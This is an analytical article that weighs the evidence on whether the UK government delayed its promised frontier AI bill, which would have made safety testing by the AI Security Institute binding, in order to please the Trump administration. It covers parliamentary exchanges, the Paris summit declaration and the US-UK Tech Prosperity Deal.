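# Did the UK delay its AI bill to align with the Trump administration?

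## What Labour promised and what The Guardian reported

On 24 February 2025, The Guardian reported that UK ministers had delayed a promised law on the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models until at least that summer. Unnamed sources in the governing Labour Party said ministers wanted to align with Donald Trump's new administration and feared the law might make the UK less attractive to AI companies.

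In 2024 Labour planned a short law, usually called the AI bill, that would have placed binding duties on developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Only a handful of companies build such models. No text of the bill ever came before Parliament. The bill was indisputably late, but that alone does not prove that Trump's return to the White House contributed to the delay, or the much stronger claim that aligning with Trump was the main reason for it. Much commentary has treated the delay as proof of both.

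### The pledge and the King's Speech

Labour proposed binding rules for AI before it took office. Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, a law firm's briefing, traces the idea to February 2024, when Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, proposed a statutory code that would require AI companies to share their testing data. Labour's manifesto for the 4 July general election, *Change* (2024), promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The pledge appears under the heading "Driving innovation", in the section on economic growth, and the same page also promises to support the AI sector and remove planning barriers to new data centres. Labour therefore planned from the start both to regulate the industry and to support it, so a minister who later worried about balancing the two may not have been thinking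 about the Trump administration.

Labour won, Kyle became technology secretary, and on 17 July the government set out its programme in the King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads to open a session of Parliament. It lists the laws ministers plan to introduce. In the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), the King said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developing the most powerful models. The text names planned bills in brackets after the sentences that announce them. It names the Employment Rights Bill this way just before the sentence on AI, but names no bill after the AI sentence itself. The Institute for Government's *What was in the 2024 King's Speech?* lists 40 bills in the speech and its accompanying notes, the most since 2005, and none is an AI bill. Governments can introduce bills that a King's Speech leaves out,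 so the omission did not rule out an AI bill.

This surprised people because many had predicted an AI law, as Euronews (2024) noted on the day. Nover, in *From Sunak to Starmer*, wrote that the government had pulled the bill from the speech at the last minute for undisclosed reasons. Outsiders could only guess at them. One technology leader told the Financial Times that ministers probably did not want to upset their "growth narrative". Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, pointed to limits on how many bills each department gets in a session. Horten (2024), in *Whatever happened to the AI Bill?*, thought ministers might simply have realised that the subject was complex and a bill would take time to draft. But this was July 2024, when Joe Biden was president and the US election was nearly four months away, so the bill's first disappearance can hardly have been a concession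 to a Trump administration.

### What the bill would have done

Frontier developers were already letting governments test their models under voluntary commitments, which were made at international summits and had no legal force. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump* (Jackson, 2025), on the news site TechRepublic, reports that nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed at the UK-hosted summit in November 2023 to submit models for government safety evaluations before release. In the UK, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, does the testing. The arrangement is weak because a company can abandon a voluntary commitment once doing so is more profitable, as the law firm RPC pointed out in *The UK's new AI Bill* (2024).

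Kyle described the remedy in a written statement, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Kyle, 2024), on 26 July 2024, nine days after the King's Speech. The statement promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. The institute was an ordinary part of Kyle's department and existed at ministers' discretion; an Act of Parliament would give it a remit that only Parliament could take away. The "highly targeted" requirements on companies would apply to the small number of developers of the most powerful models, with a focus on the systems "of tomorrow and not today", and would create no new rules for businesses that merely use AI. Computing reported that Kyle also assured technology firms that summer that the measure would not become a "Christmas tree bill", one on which everybody hangs a favourite cause.

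The plan would require companies to submit to testing, and the testing body would no longer depend on the government's goodwill. In his statement, Kyle did not specify a threshold for which models counted as the most powerful, a penalty for developers that refused testing, or whether AISI could hold back a model that failed. He said a consultation would follow "shortly". At that stage, the government would publish proposals and invite comment.

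### A timetable that kept moving

Over the following months, ministers and their briefings gave several dates for the bill. The Financial Times, as Horten relayed it, reported that Kyle and the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had discussed the bill at a meeting with Google, Microsoft and Apple, and that the government planned to have it ready by the end of 2024. The "old" timetable in The Guardian's later story therefore has support from a second newspaper. In mid-October RPC was still telling clients to expect the bill that year, with a consultation probably before the year ended.

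Kyle made his best-known promise, to legislate on AI within the next year, at a Financial Times conference in November 2024. According to the newspaper's report, dated 6 November and excerpted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, he spoke "on Wednesday", the day after the US election, when Trump's victory became clear. Kyle said the voluntary agreement on testing was "working, it's a good code", but the bill would make such agreements binding on leading developers and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, publicly funded but run at a distance from ministers.

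The promise is poor evidence that Trump's win made no difference later, because the minister was giving a prepared speech the morning after the US election and had no time to rethink the policy. It is also unclear how firm the promise was. The excerpt says the bill would go to MPs in the current parliament, which could run until 2029, whereas Tech Monitor wrote of the current parliamentary session, a much shorter period. A law "in the next year" could also mean a bill introduced before Christmas and passed in 2025, so the speech does not show that the end-of-2024 plan had already been dropped.

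On 10 January 2025 the government replied to a report on AI governance by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises Kyle's department. It agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult shortly on binding requirements for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems" (quoted in Wiggin's *Governance of AI*). Three days later, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), a response to fifty recommendations on growing the industry, repeated the promise to consult on legislation and to make AISI a statutory body, and gave "Spring 2025" as the delivery date.

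These two documents count against the view that Trump's election stopped the bill at once. Ministers published them two months after the election and about a week before the inauguration, and the commitment in them is as firm as it was the previous July. They also make The Guardian's February report less surprising, because most of the delay could be inferred from the January timetable. A government that planned to consult in spring, read the replies and then settle its proposals was unlikely to bring a bill to Parliament before summer.

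### The report of 24 February

The Guardian's story supported some of its claims better than others. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reports that the bill had been due before Christmas and would now come in summer 2025 at the earliest, according to three Labour sources. The sources did not quite agree on the state of the bill. In Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, a senior Labour source says there were still "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like", while another suggests that a bill had been ready before Christmas and that ministers had held it back. Both could be right, since officials can draft clauses before ministers have settled the policy. The January reply fits the first account better. A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises it as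 leaving the bill's central definition, how the law would capture the most powerful models, to the coming consultation.

If ministers had a finished bill and held it back, someone chose to delay it for a reason, but if they had no agreed proposals, part of the delay may just have been slow policy work.

The accounts give two motives for the delay, alignment with Washington and fear of putting off AI companies. Jackson reports that the anonymous Labour sources said ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration. According to Computing, the source who told The Guardian about the finished bill said ministers were reluctant because it might make the UK a less attractive place for AI research and business. City AM also describes ministers as wary of discouraging investment, particularly from American technology firms.

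The two motives, worry about investment and a wish to please President Trump, are hard to separate in practice because most of the companies concerned are American and the administration had taken up their complaints about regulation. But they imply different timing. Worry about investment would have affected a British government whoever won the US election in November, and the "growth narrative" remark shows that at least one person in the industry suspected this was happening in July 2024. A wish to please Trump could have influenced the government only after he won. The February story is good evidence that people in Labour were talking about both motives, but it does not show how much each contributed to the delay.

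The government did not accept that it had changed course. A spokesperson told The Guardian that ministers were still refining their proposals and would launch a public consultation "in due course". Jackson quotes a fuller version, given to the same newspaper for a later story, in which the department said it was "clear in its ambition to bring forward AI legislation" and that its proposals would "incentivise innovation and investment". Patrick Vallance, the science minister, had used much the same words in the House of Lords on 10 February, two weeks before the first story appeared (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the motive, and replaced the earlier "shortly" and "Spring 2025" with "in due course", which set no date.

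### How far unnamed party sources can go

A "Labour source" can be an MP, an adviser to a minister or an official at party headquarters, and the label does not show that the person was present when ministers made decisions. But people in those positions do hear what colleagues expect, which plans have become less of a priority and what explanations are circulating. Three sources are decent evidence on such matters. One told The Guardian that the bill was "properly in the background", a remark repeated in Computing's *IT Essentials*. The sources were right about the timetable, since no bill had appeared by summer 2025.

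The three sources may be wrong about the reason for the delay even though they were right about the timetable. They may all have been repeating one briefing, and some may have had a motive for talking. A supporter of the bill might have hoped to embarrass ministers into reviving it, and someone close to ministers might have been happy for the Trump administration to read that the UK was being accommodating. The question could be settled by a record from the time that states the decision and the reasons for it, such as official advice to Kyle, a letter between ministers or the minutes of the Cabinet committee that schedules bills. None of the accounts of the story mentions such a record.

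The outlets that took up the story did not add to its sourcing either, so their articles do not corroborate it. Computing and Jackson credit The Guardian. City AM's "three Labour sources" are almost certainly The Guardian's, though City AM does not name the paper and a reader could take them for a second confirmation. Its article contains no reporting of its own on the motive, and the two lawyers it quotes discuss the merits of regulation, not why ministers delayed.

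Later accounts made the claim sound firmer. On 6 March, the law firm Lewis Silkin wrote of "indications" that the UK "may be seeking" to align itself with the Trump administration, but by the end of the same note it attributed the delay to a "strategic decision" to do so. Computing stated as fact that fear of an American backlash had "repeatedly" delayed the bill, though such fear cannot explain the bill's omission in July 2024. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* refers to an "announcement" that the government was delaying the bill "indefinitely". The Guardian's sources had spoken of a delay until at least the summer, and the government had not announced any delay.

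The people who spoke on the record were critics and questioners. Lewis Silkin quotes Lord Holmes, a peer with his own AI bill before the House of Lords, as saying the government seemed to have changed tack, "siding instead with the US and Big Tech". Chi Onwurah is the more interesting witness because she is a Labour MP and chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which follows this policy. She told The Guardian in March, as Jackson reports, that after Kyle's November speech she had understood the bill to be "coming soon", but she now doubted it. She said her committee had asked Vallance whether the missing bill was a response to attacks on Europe's approach to AI by the US vice-president, JD Vance, and by Elon Musk. She suspected much the same thing as The Guardian's sources, but was still asking ministers for the reason.

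## What ministers told Parliament

By the time Onwurah voiced that suspicion, her committee had questioned both Kyle and Vallance in public, and ministers had answered questions about the bill in the House of Lords and in writing. Ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament have to resign by convention, so they are unlikely to have lied outright on the record. But they don't have to answer every question, and Vallance did not really answer the one that matters most here.

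### Kyle in December

On 3 December 2024, four weeks after Trump's election, the Labour MP Allison Gardner asked Kyle what the key components of the bill would be (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). Kyle replied that frontier AI had become so powerful that "the time has come" to put the voluntary commitments into law. He did not think any of the MPs present could go on television and justify leaving them voluntary. He also said AISI would become an arm's-length body with objectives set in statute, so that no minister, "including me", could interfere with it.

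Kyle also said he would not disrupt "the settled regulatory levels", and repeated this assurance because the industry "might be listening". So seven weeks before Trump took office, he was already worrying about how AI companies would react to the bill.

He understated the work involved in legislating. He spoke of "merely" putting an existing "voluntary code" into law. A note added to the transcript at his request corrects "voluntary code" to the voluntary commitments from the AI safety summits. Parliament could not simply enact those commitments until the questions Kyle had left open in July, such as which models the law would cover, were settled.

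The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025) used this hearing as supporting evidence. The newspaper wrote that Kyle had "appeared to suggest" in December that the bill was at an advanced stage, whereas Vallance told MPs in February that no bill existed. The claim about Kyle is shaky, because in his answer to Gardner he gave no date and did not mention a draft. He sounded certain that the country needed the law, but that does not show that a bill was nearly ready.

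### "There is no Bill at the moment"

Vallance faced questions on two consecutive days in February. On 10 February Lord Holmes asked in the Lords whether the government would legislate on AI in 2025. According to Parallel Parliament, Vallance repeated the promise of a law for "the frontier space" but did not give a year. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative who had been AI minister under Rishi Sunak, complained that Labour kept promising a bill but said little about it, and asked for reassurance "that there is actually a plan". Vallance said that ministers were still refining the proposals. Lord Patel asked what needed regulating that existing regulators did not already cover. Vallance replied that frontier models were "the unregulated area" and that the government would seek "some form of legislation in due course".

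The next morning, while the AI Action Summit was meeting in Paris, Vallance appeared before Onwurah's committee with Alexandra Jones, the department's director general for science. The committee's *Work of the Science Minister* (2025) records the exchange. Jon Pearce, a Labour MP, asked about the bill's progress. Vallance said the government was committed to it and would consult in due course, but he could give no further timelines. He said the bill would cover only frontier AI, because regulators should deal with most AI at the point where people use it, and would put AISI on a statutory footing "as part of that process". In substance, this was still roughly the bill Kyle had described in December.

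Pearce then asked whether Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI had affected the drafting of the bill and AISI's partnership with its American counterpart. Biden's order, signed in October 2023, had among other things required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the US government. Trump revoked it on his first day in office. Vallance replied that "there is no Bill at the moment", only "a series of discussions around what it might look like", and that there would be a consultation. He added that AISI was "going ahead exactly as it always has". Pearce invited Jones to add something, but she declined.

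Vallance's reply that no bill existed answers Pearce's question about drafting only in the literal sense. Pearce plainly wanted to know whether events in Washington had changed the government's plans. Even before anyone wrote a clause, the repeal could have affected what ministers wanted in the bill or how soon they wanted to start on it. Vallance's answer is consistent with either effect, and with no influence at all. It also doesn't refute The Guardian's source, who said that an "iteration" of the bill had existed for months, because in parliamentary usage a text becomes a bill only when a minister introduces it.

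Vallance's evasion is only slight evidence of American influence. If Trump had been a factor, Vallance had an obvious reason not to say so. But a cautious minister might well have avoided the question even if the repeal had made no difference, because saying so would have meant announcing that Britain would press on with its bill while the US vice-president was in Paris attacking European regulation.

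### Common rules and deference

Later in the same session, Vallance gave his own reason for not rushing. Onwurah had asked whether British rules would diverge from those of the EU, whose AI Act had been criticised in Paris that week. Vallance answered that it was "pretty pointless ending up with completely bespoke regulation in one country", because AI is a global business. He said the government was working with the EU and the US to see where rules could match. In his experience, countries' rules tend to differ at first, while governments work out what they want, and then converge quite quickly so that companies can build products for an international market.

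This argument is reasonable, and would be under any US president. A frontier developer trains one model and sells it almost everywhere. If the UK alone demanded a particular test, the developer could pay for the test to reach one medium-sized market, or it could release the model in Britain late or not at all. Delaying or withholding the model would be harder if several large markets shared the rule. Vallance was still making this argument in July 2025, when he told the Lords that AI was "not a domestic but a global issue", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

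Wanting common rules is different from deferring to Washington. A government that wants common rules considers how many other countries have, or will soon have, the same rule, and treats the US as one large market among several. If the EU and a few other countries agreed on testing rules that the US administration disliked, that government could still join them. A government that defers to Washington would stay out for fear of losing trade, investment or goodwill.

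In February 2025, Trump had just revoked the nearest American equivalent of the planned British law, so the UK had lost its best chance of matching US rules. A government that wanted to please Trump and one that only wanted to match US rules would both have paused the bill, and an outsider could not have told them apart. Even if nobody in London was trying to please him, Trump contributed to the delay, because his repeal changed what there was to harmonise with. Someone can therefore accept everything Vallance said and still think the bill would have moved faster under a different president.

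However, the argument for common rules does not explain the whole delay. It hardly applies to the bill Kyle had described in December, which was meant to make binding a set of promises that the leading companies had already given to several governments at once, so its requirements would hardly have been bespoke. The argument also does not explain why the consultation slipped, since a consultation binds nobody and ministers could have used it to ask how British rules should fit with American and European ones.

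Kyle's December evidence is mixed on whether the argument was a late invention. Asked about social media algorithms that spread disinformation, he said the UK could not solve the problem alone and would need "statecraft" with other countries, "particularly the United States". So the idea predated Trump's inauguration, though not his election. But Kyle was talking about online safety, and when he described the AI bill a few minutes earlier, he had not suggested that Britain needed to wait for anyone.

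### A law for systems that did not yet exist

Lord Holmes asked about legislation again on 29 April. Vallance told the Lords that the government was still refining its proposals so that they would be proportionate and would "incentivise investment and innovation" (Hansard, 2025). He said the consultation would come "later this year" and would deal with newer models, which he described as "advanced general intelligence and superintelligence, as it arrives". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, and superintelligence means one that does it much better.

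In *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex, Hersey (2025) took this as a sign that ministers would reserve the bill for more advanced technology than people had expected. If that is right, the change was large, because the bill Kyle described in December would have bound the companies that were already submitting models to AISI. A law that applied only to AGI would not have covered any model on sale in April 2025, and testing of those models would have stayed voluntary. AI companies and the Trump administration would presumably both have objected less to the later version.

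But ministers had been saying similar things since July 2024, when Kyle promised a focus on the systems "of tomorrow and not today". On 21 November, about two weeks after the US election, a minister told the Lords that binding requirements would come "as we move towards the potential of true artificial general intelligence", adding that "we are not there yet" (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, 2024). Vallance used a similar phrase before Onwurah's committee in February. Kyle, just back from Paris, told MPs on 12 February that progress towards AGI was "happening faster than anybody imagined". That would also be a technical reason to write the law for the next systems rather than the current ones.

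Vallance's wording in April was also broader than the headline. Camrose asked him to flesh out the scope, timing and purpose of the law, and he addressed only the scope. He said the law would look at AGI "and the emergence of new, cutting-edge AI", which could easily cover each new generation of frontier models. The April exchange is therefore only weak evidence that the law's target had changed.

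### No confession and no denial

In March, Onwurah mentioned Vance and Musk when she recounted the committee's question to Vallance. Her account was sharper than anything in the AI part of the February hearing, where Pearce had asked about Biden's order and Onwurah about divergence from the EU. Still, by March she could not tell whether the government meant to carry out the policy, and her doubts deserve more weight than an ordinary backbencher's because she knew where the policy came from. At the December hearing, she declared that she and Kyle had worked together in opposition on some of the department's policies and ambitions.

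No minister seems to have denied outright that Trump's return delayed the bill, despite several opportunities to do so. On 29 April the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked whether Britain was "going backwards" on AI safety after failing to sign the Paris declaration. Vallance said that it was "most certainly not" and pointed to AISI's work, which addressed Britain's commitment to safety but not whether Trump's return had delayed the bill. In May the department received a written question about how a planned technology partnership with the US might affect British AI regulation. According to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it replied that it would be "inappropriate to comment" on future discussions and that the government continued "to consider international context when developing policy". That comes close to conceding that American views had some influence, but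 almost any government could say the same about almost any policy.

When Onwurah asked Kyle on 12 February why the UK had not signed in Paris, he cited national security, according to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2025). Ministers were less specific about the bill, saying only that the subject was complicated and fast-moving and that they were refining their proposals. This may well have been true, but it does not explain why a consultation due in spring no longer had a date by February.

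### Testing the dates

Kyle promised the law the day after the US election and argued for it firmly four weeks later. He would hardly have done so if ministers had changed their plans as soon as Trump won, though the Guardian wrote that "Trump's election has led to a rethink". The January documents also suggest that ministers had not changed their plans then, as does a written statement that Kyle made on 3 February, two weeks after the inauguration, which appears in Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025). The statement was about the cyber-security of AI, but in it Kyle also promised that the government would place "binding requirements" on the companies building the most powerful systems, through "highly targeted legislation".

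These statements are weaker evidence than they look. Departments keep repeating agreed wording until ministers approve a change, and the sentence in the February statement closely resembles earlier ones, so ministers could have been privately reconsidering the bill since November. The statements also promise legislation, mostly without a date, so a government that had decided to wait six months or a year could have made them all honestly.

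On 13 January the government promised to consult and gave spring 2025 as the delivery date. By 10 February Vallance would say only "in due course", and by the end of April the consultation had slipped to later in the year. The firm date disappeared from ministers' answers within four weeks, during which Trump was inaugurated and repealed Biden's order. A rethink around the inauguration fits this sequence well, and better than a rethink at the election does.

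Ministers' later statements also left out some of the earlier detail. On 24 February, the day The Guardian's story appeared, Kyle told Parliament in another written statement that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He mentioned neither the bill nor a statutory footing for the institute, though a short statement about a name might leave those out for no particular reason. In March, however, an MP asked specifically about giving the institute regulatory powers over frontier models. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, Feryal Clark (2025), a junior minister in Kyle's department, repeated the general ambition to legislate and said the government was committed to "supporting and growing" the institute, but did not address the question of powers or repeat the promise to put the institute into law. Ten days earlier, Clark had told Parliament that the government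 remained "committed to introducing targeted rules" on the most powerful models, so the government had not dropped the pledge itself.

In late January 2025, during the same four weeks as Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a capable model that it said had cost far less to train than its American rivals. Vallance told the committee on 11 February that DeepSeek had shown there would be "more than a handful of companies" making large language models. This complicated Labour's promise to regulate "the handful of companies" at the frontier. Vallance did not connect the two, but officials still working out which companies the law would cover would have had good reason to reconsider then, whoever was US president.

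## The Paris declaration and the technology deals with Washington

While the date for the consultation was slipping, Britain did not sign an international declaration on AI that the Trump administration had rejected. Later that month, Starmer said alongside Trump at the White House that their two countries took a similar approach to AI. These acts were public, so the evidence for them doesn't depend on anonymous sources, but most of them fit more than one motive.

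### The refusal in Paris

The AI Action Summit met on 10 and 11 February 2025 and ended with a leaders' statement that imposed no legal duties. The Prime Minister of Canada published the text. The signatories affirmed six priorities, including wider access to AI, "making AI sustainable for people and the planet" and closer international cooperation. They also praised the earlier summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments launched there.

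Accounts differ on how many signed. The Canadian list has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, 60 in all. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives 60 countries, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* puts the number of signatories at 64. Some governments may have signed late. China and India are on the official list, and so are Australia, Canada and New Zealand, the three countries that share intelligence most closely with Britain and the US.

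Vice-President Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that he complained about the cost of complying with the EU's Digital Services Act and privacy rules. According to the Law Gazette, he also said the administration was troubled by reports that foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that "America cannot and will not accept that". Vance was talking mainly about the EU, but his objection would also have applied to a British law on frontier developers, most of which are American.

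The British government said it "agreed with much" of the declaration but objected that it offered too little "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with the harder questions about national security. The text supports both objections. The words "national security" do not appear in it, and on governance the leaders mostly called for dialogue and noted work going on elsewhere.

Britain complained that the declaration did too little, which was not the American objection. Washington gave no immediate reason for refusing, as Reuters noted, but Vance attacked excessive regulation in his speech, and LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) mentions reports that the Americans disliked the wording on "sustainable and inclusive AI". Britain also signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. If it had simply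 been copying the American position, it probably would not have signed the one on sustainability.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, questioned the government's explanation, telling the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". His doubt was reasonable, because governments often sign communiqués that leave out things they care about, and Britain's closest intelligence partners had signed this one. In *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), published by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, warned that Britain risked its reputation as a leader on trustworthy AI. His warning concerns the consequences of ministers' refusal to sign and offers little evidence of why they refused.

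Some people, whether or not they supported the refusal, linked it to the UK's relationship with the US. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". An analyst quoted by Zampa (2025) thought the refusal might "win some favour with Trump". Neither claimed to know what ministers had discussed.

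Downing Street denied any such motive. "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest," a spokesperson said. No minister seems to have given such a blunt denial about the AI bill. That difference doesn't show that the suspicion about the bill was more accurate, because the spokesperson may just have been asked a blunter question. Downing Street also could not comfortably have given any other answer, whether or not the denial was true.

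The government was still giving the same explanation on 24 July 2025, when Baroness Twycross, a minister who had answered a question about Paris in the Lords, repeated it almost word for word in a letter to Lord Effingham. She also named the two agreements that Britain did sign and said that AI legislation "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security" (Twycross, 2025). This consistency over five months shows little more than that the departments had agreed on what to say.

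The security objection was probably sincere, but it is hard to believe that Britain would have refused to sign for that reason alone. Had the US signed, Britain would have stood out among its allies for rejecting a text it mostly liked over what was missing from it. The American refusal made a British one much less damaging diplomatically, and possibly useful.

Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration is indirect evidence about the AI bill, though. Signing would not have obliged Britain to legislate, and it remained free to do so after refusing. If anything, a government that thought the world was doing too little about the security risks of AI had a reason to speed up its own bill. Vance's speech also cannot explain why the consultation no longer had a spring date, since Vallance was already saying only "in due course" the day before.

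### From Paris to the White House

On 21 February, three days before The Guardian's story, Trump signed the White House memorandum *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025). In it, he promised tariffs and other responses where a foreign government imposed a discriminatory or disproportionate tax, fine or "other burden" on American companies. He asked his trade representative to decide whether to reopen an investigation into Britain's Digital Services Tax. He also ordered an inquiry into whether British or EU policies pushed American companies to moderate content in ways that undermined free speech.

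The text does not mention AI law, but its general language is broad enough to cover it. Officials were to consider regulations that could "inhibit the growth or intended operation of United States companies", as well as measures that might make a company jeopardise its intellectual property. They were also to set up a process for American businesses to report foreign rules that disproportionately harmed them. US officials could have seen the AI bill's narrow scope, which was meant to reassure industry, as discrimination, because nearly all the developers it would have covered were American or American-owned. Compulsory testing of unreleased models could also have prompted complaints about trade secrets.

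Ministers therefore had reason to worry about how the US would react to their bill, even if nobody in Washington had mentioned it. The memorandum came too late to have caused the first delay, but it would have been a reason not to set a new date.

Starmer met Trump on 27 February. In the American Presidency Project's transcript, *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Keir Starmer* (2025), Starmer called the two countries leaders in AI and said they took a similar approach: "Instead of overregulating these new technologies, we're seizing the opportunities that they offer." He then announced that they would begin work on an economic deal "with advanced technology at its core". Downing Street's account, *PM meeting with President Trump* (2025), describes the aim as a trade deal "focused on tech" and leaves out the remark about regulation.

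Starmer made the remark three days after The Guardian's report, and it is good evidence that he wanted Trump to think of Britain as a country that regulated AI lightly. Trump's opening statement had covered Ukraine, defence spending and trade but not AI, so Starmer brought up regulation himself. The remark does not confirm the report, though, because he said nothing about the bill and could have argued that a short law for a few companies was not over-regulation. Kyle had been making roughly that argument since July 2024.

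A private exchange from earlier that month shows a similar concern with tone. On 8 February Peter Mandelson, Starmer's choice as ambassador to Washington, advised Kyle on a speech for the Munich Security Conference. *Peter Kyle agreed to include 'more positive language' in AI speech* reports that Mandelson suggested more positive language about AI "before you get into the security stuff". Kyle called the advice very good and said he would act on it. The advice was about presentation, and Mandelson might have given it for any audience of investors. Still, the exchange is a rare written record of the minister responsible for the bill agreeing to change what he said about AI on the incoming ambassador's advice.

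### The pitch for a technology partnership

The first agreement came in May 2025 and was mostly about goods. Washington cut some tariffs on British cars, and the two governments left much else, including digital trade, for later. The US Trade Representative, the office that negotiates for the president, published a summary, USTR's *Fact Sheet*, which ended with an unusually blunt complaint. The US was "disappointed" that Britain had not fully dealt with the Digital Services Tax, which "should be removed promptly". American negotiators were evidently willing to criticise a British policy publicly on the day they celebrated a deal, but they did not name the AI bill.

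British representatives presented light regulation as one of the country's attractions. In May Mandelson, by then ambassador, urged the two governments not to stifle new technologies "through excessive regulation" (Diss Express). In July he told journalists in Washington that Britain, free of EU rules, could regulate technology in a "friendly way", though he added that it was conscious of online harms and the protection of children (Bloomberg Government's *UK-US Tech Union Benefits From Brexit, British Ambassador Says* (2025)). A government making this pitch would have found it awkward to publish a bill imposing new duties on the companies it was trying to attract.

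The UK government badly wanted the technology deal. The New Statesman (2025) described technology as the one part of the trade negotiations that could advance Labour's own programme, while the rest was about limiting damage. A letter that the government released in November 2026 also suggests that it was eager for a deal. Cole (2026), in *Peter Mandelson advised UK PM to pile praise on Trump, emails show*, reports that on 21 July 2025 Mandelson told Starmer it was "vital" to use Trump's visit to Scotland to make progress on a technology partnership. He suggested that Starmer might mention the passage of Trump's main tax and spending law as a notable achievement.

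The letter is useful evidence because Mandelson wrote it for Starmer and not for the public. It shows British officials looking for ways to please Trump so that they could get a technology agreement. But flattering Trump did not require a change in policy, and the passages Cole quotes do not suggest holding back a law.

In September Kyle, who had just moved from technology secretary to business and trade secretary, went to Washington to discuss the AI part of the agreement. He met Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House adviser on AI (MLex's *UK, US officials meet to discuss AI, tech and trade* (2025)).

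### What the Tech Prosperity Deal says

Trump and Starmer signed the Tech Prosperity Deal at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, on 18 September 2025. The White House's text, *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technologies. It is not legally binding and commits neither side to spending money. Either government can withdraw by giving notice.

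Two of the listed AI projects are relevant to the bill. The governments said they intended to work on "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". They also planned a closer partnership between AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This would include developing better ways to test models and learning more about what the most advanced ones can do.

The term "pro-innovation" in the first item is broad, and British ministers were already describing their own proposals as a way to "incentivise innovation", although an opponent of the AI bill could still have quoted the item against it. The second item, if anything, helps the case for the bill, because it gave AISI a role in the relationship with Washington, and a statutory footing would have made the institute a more dependable partner. The governments also agreed to cooperate within each country's national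 legislation. Passing the AI bill would therefore not have contradicted the memorandum.

The memorandum "becomes operative alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the wider trade deal of May, but it does not define substantive progress. The US could therefore hold up cooperation on AI because of a dispute about beef or taxes, which gave the UK government a reason to avoid starting new disputes.

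The £31 billion figure that headlines often attached to the deal was the total of separate investment pledges by companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and CoreWeave, which the British government announced on 16 September, as TechInformed explains. The memorandum did not include this money. Microsoft pledged most of it, about $30 billion according to *Trump and Starmer Sign 'Groundbreaking' Billion-Dollar U.K.-U.S. Tech Prosperity Deal* (Sutherland, 2025).

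The pledges gave ministers another reason to worry about deterring AI companies, but they were not firm commitments. In 2026 OpenAI paused its Stargate UK data-centre project, citing energy costs and regulatory uncertainty, according to City AM's *Peter Kyle touts US opportunities as OpenAI pauses UK investment*.

### Suspension and partial revival

The US suspended the deal within three months, in the week beginning 8 December 2025. *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (Fattahi, 2025) gives the date as 16 December, but that seems to be when the news spread. The New York Times was first to report the suspension, on 13 December, in an article linked in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). British officials confirmed on Monday, 15 December, that the US had suspended the deal the week before, according to the Financial Times, as relayed in Michael West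 Media's *US suspends technology deal with Britain* (2025).

Kratsios invoked the clause on substantive progress and said he hoped to resume work (China Daily's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025)). The Financial Times stressed US grievances over rules on food and industrial goods, while the New York Times named online safety rules, the Digital Services Tax and food safety, according to ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain*. The tax was a new source of friction because the government had just left it unchanged in the Budget (City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*).

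Kirkwood, citing the Financial Times, writes that talks restarted in February 2026 but the two sides remained stuck on the tax and on online safety. By late October she still described the revival as partial. Meanwhile, according to Lacey (2026) in *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*, Trump had threatened a "big tariff" on Britain in April and a 100% tariff on any country with a digital services tax in June.

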